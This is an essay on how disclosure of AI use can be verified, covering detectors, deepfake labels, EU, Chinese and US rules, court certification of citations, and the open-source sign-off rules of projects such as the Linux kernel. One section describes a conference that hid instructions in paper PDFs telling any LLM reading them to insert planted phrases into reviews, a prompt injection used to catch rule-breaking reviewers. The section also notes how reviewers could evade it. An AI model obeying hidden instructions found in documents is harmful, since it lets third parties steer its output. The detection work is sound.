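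A detector that classifies single papers can also flag papers written without AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran one on articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that requires disclosure. By March 2025 it flagged 11.2% of them, and only a few articles disclosed AI use. In the months before generative AI became popular, the detector had flagged between 0% and 2.2%. If it still wrongly flagged 2.2% of articles in 2025, up to a fifth of that year's flags could be false.

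The detector also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had declared AI use. If it caught undeclared use at the same rate, the true share of papers with some AI help would be between 24% and 28%, more than twice the share flagged. The unflagged 60% may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% threshold, in which case their authors declared uses that the detector was not set to flag. Either way, the gap between declared and actual use is large, but nobody can say how much of the undeclared use broke the rules.

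Fear of judgement partly explains why people don't disclose AI use. Researchers in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) called disclosure an "honour" system because nobody verifies it. Some were unsure what counted as AI use, and one would mention it only if it was substantial. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that, in economics working papers, lone authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. Fear for one's reputation should have had the opposite effect, because readers know who used AI when a lone author discloses it but may not when a team does. Co-authors may fail to disclose for other reasons, such as not knowing what the others did.

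### Labels on social media

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. The researchers collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of them manually checked a random 500. Among the 400 posts in that sample found through these risk-related keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

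With only 43 cases, the margin of error runs from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also identified artificial posts by eye, with an unknown error rate. They counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried an AI label from the platform. If platforms also tend to miss the best fakes, the true labelling rate is below 33%.

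A second test avoided this problem by using content known to be AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten popular AI tools with the providers' standard marks intact, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. Platforms also commonly stripped the marks after upload, which makes it harder for anyone else to check.

These results are better than earlier ones. In June 2025, AI Forensics found that between 41% and 58% of the AI content it collected on TikTok had no label, and that only three of 13 AI posts on Instagram had one. Creators had applied most of the labels in the 2025 audit. In the 2026 audit, they had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had applied the rest. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence about marks and automatic checks than about people's willingness to disclose.

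An unlabelled deepfake can be legal. The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and many of the posts predated the duty to label. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on large platforms, lists labels as one way to reduce risk but does not require them.

### What Article 50(4) requires

Article 50(4) of the AI Act imposes two disclosure duties on professional users of AI. The first covers deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech qualifies, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Publishers must consider their likely audience, including children and older people who may be easier to fool.

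The label must be visible or audible when someone first encounters the content, without any special tool, so a publisher cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a less intrusive disclosure, such as a line in the credits. An advertisement in which an artificial influencer tests a real product does not qualify for this exception.

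The second duty covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health, science or the economy. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a chatbot's news summary that only one user sees. Publishers do not have to label a text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

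The start dates also differ in how easily an authority can verify them. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, so investigators have to establish when a deepfake was made, the same problem they face with unmarked text. For text, the duty depends on the publication date, which anyone can look up. An article that AI wrote in July but that appeared in September needs a label unless someone reviewed it.

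### Checking the editorial exemption

Under the exemption, a newspaper whose editors properly review everything never has to label its text, so the authority does not need to find out which articles AI wrote. But the authority must then establish whether a person reviewed each article, which the finished text does not show either.

The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for the exemption from disclosure. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval does not count, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off.

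Publishers must keep much less evidence. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, publishers without existing media standards must name the person responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. Bontcheva and colleagues state that these publishers need not document the review of individual texts. Established media companies can rely on their existing procedures. An inspector may therefore find a sound policy but no record of whether anyone followed it on a given day.

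An inspector can catch the worst cases with arithmetic. Suppose a website publishes 300 AI articles a day and employs two editors. If checking the facts in a short article takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 300 would take 75 hours a day. Two editors working eight hours each can review only 64 articles. The inspector needs only the site's output and its staff list, both of which are hard to fake for long.

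For smaller publishers, an authority could compare when a draft entered the publishing system with when it went live, and ask for earlier versions that show corrections. It could also sample articles for invented quotations or nonexistent court cases, which a real fact-check should have caught. One such error proves little, because human editors miss things too, but errors in a tenth of the sample would be hard to explain. These checks would miss an editor who opens each article, waits ten minutes and approves it unread. The Code also protects journalists' sources and editorial independence, which limits how far an inspector can search a newsroom.

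Defenders of the exemption can answer that responsibility matters more than review. A reader harmed by a false article can find the named publisher and sue, whether or not an editor read the article. The exemption's responsibility requirement is also easy to verify, because the publisher's contact details must be public.

### China's graded labels and the American bill

The EU's optional icons distinguish content that AI generated from content it modified. China grades labels by the strength of the evidence instead. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms three cases:

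1. If the file's metadata records that AI made it, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata contains no such record but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a record nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

This lets a platform act on weak evidence without claiming to be certain. Whether the third label is fair depends on the detector. If AI generated 1% of pictures, a platform using the average specialised image detector discussed earlier would put about 98% of its "suspected" labels on real photographs. Viewers may also read "suspected" as a polite way of saying "fake".

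The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Schatz, would make AI providers mainly responsible for labelling. They would have to add both visible and machine-readable labels to images, audio and video if AI materially changed the meaning and a reasonable person would believe the content was not AI-generated. Large platforms would have to display a label on any content they received with a machine-readable label.

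| | EU, Article 50(4) | China's measures | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reveal AI use | Professional users | Providers, platforms and uploaders | Providers and large platforms |
| Is text covered? | Yes, on matters of public interest, unless reviewed | Yes | No |
| Label for uncertain cases | None | "Possibly" or "suspected" | None |
| Passing off real content as AI-made | Not covered | Bans forged labels | Bans knowingly deceptive labels |

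The American design depends least on anyone's honesty, because the label is already there when the user receives the picture. As with other provider marks, users can crop out a visible label or choose a system that adds none. The provider would also have to judge how a reasonable person would see a picture without knowing where it will appear.

### How labels change the way people see everything else

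When some items carry a warning, people tend to find the unmarked ones more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw AI labels on some pictures were more likely to believe misleading claims that came with human-made pictures. An earlier experiment on headlines did not find this effect, so it may be stronger for images.

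Viewers can reasonably trust unlabelled posts slightly more than posts in general, but they would be badly mistaken to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. In the 2026 audit, 43 of 400 posts (11%) were deepfakes. Only 14 of these were labelled, so 29 of the 386 unlabelled posts (about 8%) were deepfakes. If platforms labelled 90% of deepfakes, only about 1% of unlabelled posts would be deepfakes. Trusting unlabelled posts would then be much safer, but each deepfake that went unlabelled would also be more convincing.

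Labels can also make true content seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect in a representative sample of British adults, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which people doubted true claims because a labelled AI picture illustrated them. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the EU label is about origin and was never meant to indicate trustworthiness, but many viewers evidently treat it as a warning.

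Cautious publishers may also label too much. California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that omits a warning can be sued, while an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. Warnings therefore appear in car parks, hotels and cafés, and customers learn little from them. Article 50(4) creates a similar imbalance because it penalises missing labels but not unnecessary ones.

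Researchers have so far found more evidence of missing AI labels than of superfluous ones, probably because an AI label reduces trust in a way that a chemical warning in a car park does not. In the clearest case of over-labelling, Meta in 2024 put "Made with AI" on real photographs that photographers had only retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" after they complained. Publishers are most likely to over-label where their audience doesn't mind AI. The 95 identical conference statements suggest that a routine disclosure can become as uninformative as a Proposition 65 sign.

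The third side effect, which researchers call the liar's dividend, benefits people who are caught on a genuine recording and call it fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. The data were collected before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

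Those experiments did not test whether labels make such denials more believable. A reliable labelling system could even weaken them, since a missing label would suggest that the recording is real. At a labelling rate of 33%, though, a politician can reply that the platform failed to label this one. Someone could also put a false AI label on a real video to discredit it. The American bill would prohibit this and require large platforms to make a good-faith effort against the liar's dividend.

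### The case for disclosure duties

*In Transparency We Trust* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) rated visible labels a weak safeguard because bad actors can easily avoid them. Someone can accept this and still support disclosure duties, because most publishers are not bad actors. A broadcaster or advertising agency that hid its use of AI would risk its reputation and many years of future work, and its employees would know how it made its videos.

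Hiding AI use repeatedly makes exposure more likely. Suppose each hidden use has a 3% chance of being exposed, as in the earlier example of fines. Someone who posts one fake video is unlikely to be caught, but a publisher that hides AI use in 50 items has a 78% chance of at least one exposure, if the risks are independent. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, and each loss happens only once, disclosure is the better choice for a publisher with 23 or more such items.

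A duty to disclose also helps firms that would like to label their work but hesitate because their rivals may stay silent. A common rule reduces that competitive disadvantage, although it does not remove the trust penalty. Reimann expects that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes ordinary, in which case all firms would lose less trust by disclosing.

This defence is persuasive for publishers that readers can identify, but it does not address the implied truth effect. When honest publishers label their AI content, readers become more likely to trust unlabelled content, including content from anonymous accounts. Platforms could limit the problem by showing which accounts belong to professional publishers with a duty to label. Viewers could then treat a missing label as some evidence that an established broadcaster's video was not AI-generated, while inferring almost nothing from a missing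 label on a week-old account.

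## Self-certification in court filings, peer review and software

Under self-certification, people sign a statement about their AI use or compliance and are accountable to an authority for it. The authority still can't see whether they used AI, but it has a specific claim that later evidence may disprove, and it knows who made the claim.

Suppose a magazine buys an article from a freelancer, and a former assistant later reveals that a chatbot wrote it. Without a signed statement, the freelancer can reply that nobody asked or that the magazine's policy was unclear. A freelancer who signed "AI drafted none of this text" can use neither excuse. But if the assistant stays silent, the magazine cannot tell from the signature whether a chatbot wrote the article. In the break-even condition for fines, a signature mostly raises the penalty for getting caught and has much less effect on the chance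 of it.

### Certifying a fact and certifying a duty

Some certificates state a fact, such as "no AI was used", while others state that the signer performed a duty, such as "I checked every citation". The two look alike on a form, but an authority can test them very differently.

A judge who doubts a lawyer's statement that "no AI was used" faces all the difficulties of detecting AI use, and may also have to decide whether a grammar tool counts. The statement "I checked every citation" is easier to test, because the judge can look up the citations. If a cited case does not exist, the lawyer either did not check it or checked it badly, whether a chatbot or a careless assistant invented it. But a brief with no errors does not prove that the lawyer checked the citations, since they may have been correct by luck.

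If a brief cites 20 cases, one of them invented, and the opposing lawyer looks up five at random, the chance of finding the invented case is 25%. If four are invented, the chance of finding at least one is 72%. Looking up all 20 finds every invented case. Investigators cannot reach that certainty with a forensic detector, because more effort does not reveal whether AI wrote a finished text.

### Court orders since 2023

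Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, issued the first certification order on 30 May 2023. Days earlier, news had spread that lawyers in a New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, had cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, everyone appearing before Starr had to file a certificate at the start of the case. They could attest that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted. Both options were promises about filings not yet written, so a lawyer could sign in good faith and forget the promise months later.

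The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then proposed a similar certificate for each document. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) reports that filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed and approved all the generated text. A common objection in the 13 public comments was that existing rules already made lawyers responsible for accuracy. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for example, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reports that the court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

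Later cases support the objection that courts already had enough power. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected an appeal on its merits and, as an alternative ground, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing AI. The court had no certification rule until almost a year later.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit considered a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements (Elrod, 2026). The lawyer who signed it first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked directly, the lawyer admitted using AI, but said it was only to organise and shorten the text. The judges searched the legal databases the lawyer had named, could not find the supposed source of the quotations, and imposed a $2,500 sanction.

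A certificate might have committed the lawyer to one account from the beginning and saved the judges some of this work. It would probably not have changed the result, because the fabricated quotations were enough to prove that nobody had checked the brief. Elrod also notes that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases. Looking up a case's name does not reveal these errors, so somebody has to open the decision and search for the quoted words.

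American courts still disagree about what filers should certify. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that federal judges in western North Carolina required filers to certify with every brief that AI was not used to prepare it. Judge Fuentes withdrew an earlier disclosure order, calling it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California introduced a disclosure and certification form in January 2026, according to its notice *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025). WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that a county court in Georgia began requiring AI disclaimers in October, after prosecutors used AI to draft motions in a murder case.

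Other courts have moved from asking about AI to asking about accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, is the clearest example. It replaced several local courts' AI certificates with a single statewide rule, although the justices called the certificates reasonable. Anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, now certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and local courts may no longer require certificates about AI use. Unlike the adjacent clause, this requirement is not limited to the signer's knowledge and belief, so even an honest mistake can breach it. The judge must hear the signer before imposing a sanction.

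New York's courts took a similar approach in October. Lawyers there need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and record that they did so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reports that in November the Tenth Circuit required lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human had verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the judges can respond to violations by ignoring the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or ordering payment.

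A court that asks only about AI use can receive very few declarations. Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in any document that contains AI-generated content since late 2023. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If 1% of those filings had AI-generated content, about 280 should have contained a declaration, but at most four did.

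Crampton offered three explanations: lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the duty or were ignoring it. In Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, he adds that when someone at a conference asks who uses AI, more than half the room usually raise their hands. Some may use it only for research or email, which would not trigger the duty, but it is hard to believe that only four filings in a year contained AI text. Law360 Canada reports that 19 Canadian courts and tribunals required some form of disclosure by July 2026.

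### Invented citations and sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases from around the world in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database counts decisions, so it leaves out any invented citation that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention.

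Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October.

| American entries in the database | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers, with an order to pay money | 158 |

Including the other side's legal fees, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. About one lawyer in five received a professional sanction and about one in four had to pay, so many received only a warning or an order to explain themselves. Some courts have gone further. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required their firm to file certificates for two years. Because the certificate requirement applies only to a firm that has already broken the rules, everyone else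 avoids the paperwork.

The database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Courts could therefore punish an invented citation without identifying the system that produced it. Where the rule is about accuracy, they would not have to establish that AI was involved.

No one knows whether certification has reduced invented citations. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, while more judges were issuing certification orders. But AI use also grew quickly in those years, and there might have been even more cases without the orders. Worldwide, the count then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

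Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds more cases to the database. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The November total includes about 944 cases from before 2026, so he seems to have added roughly a quarter of those later. The third quarter of 2026 would match the second quarter's current figure with only 16% more cases.

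A proper test would compare the number of invented citations per thousand filings in courts that changed their rules and in similar courts that did not. Florida is a good place to run it because all its local certificates ended on the same day, 15 June 2026. Researchers would have to run the same citation checker on every filing from before and after that date rather than rely on the invented citations judges find, because judges may search harder after a new rule draws their attention to the problem.

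National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that certificates do not work because a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations is already breaking Rule 11, and a second signature does not change that lawyer's incentives. This argument is persuasive for lawyers but weaker for people who represent themselves, who account for about 60% of the American cases. Many of them have never heard of Rule 11, and courts could at least use a form required before filing to warn them that chatbots invent cases. They may never see a notice on a website, like the Canadian one.

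The same article proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's filing system can reject any citation without a matching document. This check would miss an invented case if a chatbot had also written its text. In *Mata*, the judge appended a copy of one such decision to the court's opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially took in the invented decision's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. A court would do better to compare citations with an independent collection of decisions than with copies supplied by the filer. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* examines how software could do such checks.

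### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML enforced a "no AI" agreement in 2026 and published an unusually detailed account of it. Researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use LLMs, so the conference had two policies. Policy A banned LLMs completely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Policy A applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

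The organisers then tested whether Policy A reviewers kept their word:

1. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file telling any LLM that read it to include both phrases in the review. A person reading the page would not see it.
3. They searched the finished Policy A reviews for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
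4. A person read every flagged review to make sure that the reviewer had not simply discovered the hidden instruction and reported it.

The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of those submitted to the conference, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted them and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews.

Authors must nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper they submit to ICML, usually one of themselves, who reviews other people's work in return. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers, 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers, had broken the agreement. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their penalty was much lighter.

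Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review across all of Policy A at one in 10,000, whereas an ordinary false-positive rate applies to each review separately. The organisers did not use a general AI detector, and their figure covers chance matches between a review and the planted phrases. Such matches are extremely unlikely because a given pair of phrases has less than a one in ten billion chance of being selected.

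The method is much worse at catching every violator. Most of the leading LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline, but a reviewer could remove the instruction, delete the phrases or type questions into a chatbot without uploading the file. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The organisers accept that it may have caught only the most careless violators, who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. The true number of violations is therefore higher than 795, possibly much higher, even though all of these reviewers had agreed to the ban.

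The agreement made the penalties easier to defend, although it did not help the organisers detect violations. Policy A banned all LLM use, so nobody had to decide whether the model had drafted a review or merely polished it. Reviewers could not plead ignorance of a policy they had accepted, and some wrote to the organisers to admit the violation. The scheme was harshest on co-authors, who could lose a paper because of a review they had never seen. A defender could answer that this risk gives research teams a reason to nominate a reliable reviewer.

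Another AI conference, ICLR, chose a different combination of rules for 2026. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose it, and they are responsible for false claims and invented references in either case. The second rule is easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether a reference exists.

### Signing for code

Open-source projects have tried banning AI-assisted contributions, using tags to disclose them, and having a person sign to take responsibility for them. The Council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which makes software for running one computer system inside another, adopted a ban in June 2025. The Linux kernel allows AI help but requires a person to sign and take responsibility for the result.

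| | Gentoo (2024) | QEMU (2025) | Linux kernel (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Contributors may not submit content made with AI help | Maintainers decline contributions "believed to" include or derive from AI output | A person must review AI-generated code, ensure that its licence is compatible and sign off |
| The rule depends on | Whether AI helped | What maintainers believe | Whether a person signed |
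| Can maintainers verify that? | Seldom | Yes | Yes, but not whether the person reviewed the code |

QEMU's wording avoids part of the problem of proof because a maintainer can reject a patch on the suspicion that AI wrote it. Suspicion is enough when the only consequence is that the project does not take the code, but it would not be enough to justify a fine or an expulsion. The wording also means that an honest programmer whose code looks machine-written may have work rejected with no way to appeal.

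Linux kernel contributors were signing off on their patches before AI coding tools existed. They add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch takes "full responsibility" for it.

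QEMU's ban rests on doubts about this statement. A language model may reproduce code from its training data without identifying its source, so even an honest contributor may not know whether the certificate is true. The kernel makes the contributor bear that risk. This gives contributors a reason to be careful but doesn't give them the missing information, so their signatures are still poor evidence of where the code came from.

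Contributors knew the fact that the kernel's "Assisted-by" tag was meant to record, but the tag still failed. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it. The tag originally had to name the model and version. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the longer version gave AI companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner still considered the tag useful for alerting reviewers who wanted to take special care with AI-assisted code.

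Some recipients of the tags did not want them either. Corbet (2026) wrote in *coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was removing them from patches before accepting the code, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy". The removals also make the tag count harder to interpret, because some untagged patches may have arrived with a tag. The maintainers adopted the shorter tag, then dropped the tag requirement altogether in October but kept the sign-off.

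Maintainers can verify more when they ask for something they can run. The Linux kernel documentation tells people who search for bugs with AI to try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and warns that maintainers may ignore a report without one. It adds that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. They can check whether a reproducer triggers the fault without knowing who wrote it. But a reproducer does not show that a fix is well designed or free of copied code, so maintainers still need someone who can answer questions about the patch.

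### Tax returns, paid auditors and honesty pledges

Tax offices have relied on signed statements for much longer, and economists have measured how truthful those statements are. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, and around 40% of the income that no third party had reported.

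The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to some employees, again chosen at random. The letters increased the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Taxpayers were legally responsible for both kinds of income, so liability alone cannot explain such a large gap. People were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of income, and the self-employed have more income that nobody else sees and may differ from employees in other ways. Still, the gap is so large that independent reporting is probably the main reason for it.

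A certificate that no AI was used is hard to check, like a plumber's declaration of cash income, because journals and courts seldom have a provider's log to compare it with. Citations are easier to check because legal databases hold matching records that the filer does not control, just as employers hold records of wages.

An independent party also needs a reason to tell the truth. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

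The experiment assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. It does suggest that a publisher's "AI-free" certificate would be worth little if the publisher could choose the firm that issued it and switch firms after a bad result.

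A much cheaper idea was to have people sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in. In a 2012 article, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they did this than when they signed at the bottom. Their field experiment covered 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 10% more miles, which would raise their premiums. Government agencies began moving signatures to the top of their forms.

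In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 participants or in a closer replication of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 article.

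These experiments compared two places to sign a form, so their failure does not show that signatures are useless. But it removes the best-known evidence that a form can make people more honest just by reminding them to be honest. A court or conference that wants a certificate to change behaviour should expect the effect to come from the possible consequences of lying.

### When a signature adds something

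In the earlier example of fines, an author gained €1,000 by hiding AI use and had a 3% chance of exposure. A €10,000 penalty creates an expected loss of only €300, so the author still profits from hiding it. A signed false statement might justify doubling the penalty, but the expected loss would still be only €600. If an independent record raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the original penalty would create an expected loss of €3,000. Certification is therefore most effective when later events are likely to expose a lie, when an independent party holds matching records, or when the signer has a reputation or licence worth far more than the fine.

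| Signed statement | What could expose a lie | What the signer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer: "These authorities exist" | Anyone can search a legal database | The case, clients and possibly a licence |
| A self-represented person: "These authorities exist" | Anyone can search a legal database | The case |
| An ICML reviewer: "I will not use an LLM" | Phrases the organisers planted, if the reviewer is careless | Their own papers |
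| A regular kernel contributor: "I reviewed this code" | Bugs, or failure to answer questions about the patch | Years of accumulated trust |
| A stranger offering one patch: "No AI was used" | Very little | Almost nothing |

Asking strangers for a certificate still has a drawback, because honest contributors will worry about whether autocomplete counts, while dishonest ones will sign anyway. A project that takes patches from strangers would get more from a statement it can check with its own tests, such as "this patch fixes the attached failing test".

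## Decisions in which a human may only be signing off

A rejected job applicant usually has only a two-line email to go on, and cannot test the decision the way a software maintainer can test a stranger's patch. The email would read the same whether a recruiter had studied the application for an hour or software had rejected it without anyone reading it. An AI-text detector would not help, since even a watermark would show only that AI helped write the email.

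Employers may also admit that they use software to screen applicants. The dispute is then about how much the software contributed, because many laws on automated decisions apply only when people contributed little or nothing. Like the EU's labelling exemption for text that an editor has reviewed, these laws depend on whether a person actually reviewed the software's output.

### Meaningful involvement and routine approval

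A person is meaningfully involved in a decision if they have the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and consider doing so. In rubber-stamping, a person formally makes the decision but accepts the software's output as a matter of course. The company can produce a record naming a person in both cases.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, companies cannot avoid the rules by inventing human involvement. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed its decisions to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the staff's part in those decisions little more than symbolic.

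People can approve decisions routinely without acting in bad faith. Recruiters may have to explain overruling the software if the new employee does badly, but they seldom have to explain agreeing with it. Agreeing is also much quicker when they have a thousand applications to review in a morning.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

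Read literally, "solely" is easy to escape, because one click by an employee would make the decision partly human. The EU Court of Justice made that escape harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a general outline and said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

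The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

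This reasoning makes the lender's final sign-off much less important and puts duties on the party that knows how the score works. But the agency's duties then depend on how lenders use the score, which it may not know. One bank might treat a low score as final, while another uses it to decide which applications deserve a closer look. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result.

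In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own a day later, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies until the Parliament and the Council pass an amendment.

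### New York City's hiring law

In New York City, employers largely decide for themselves whether their software matters enough to bring them under the law. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The original proposal would have covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final version covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that test:

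- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
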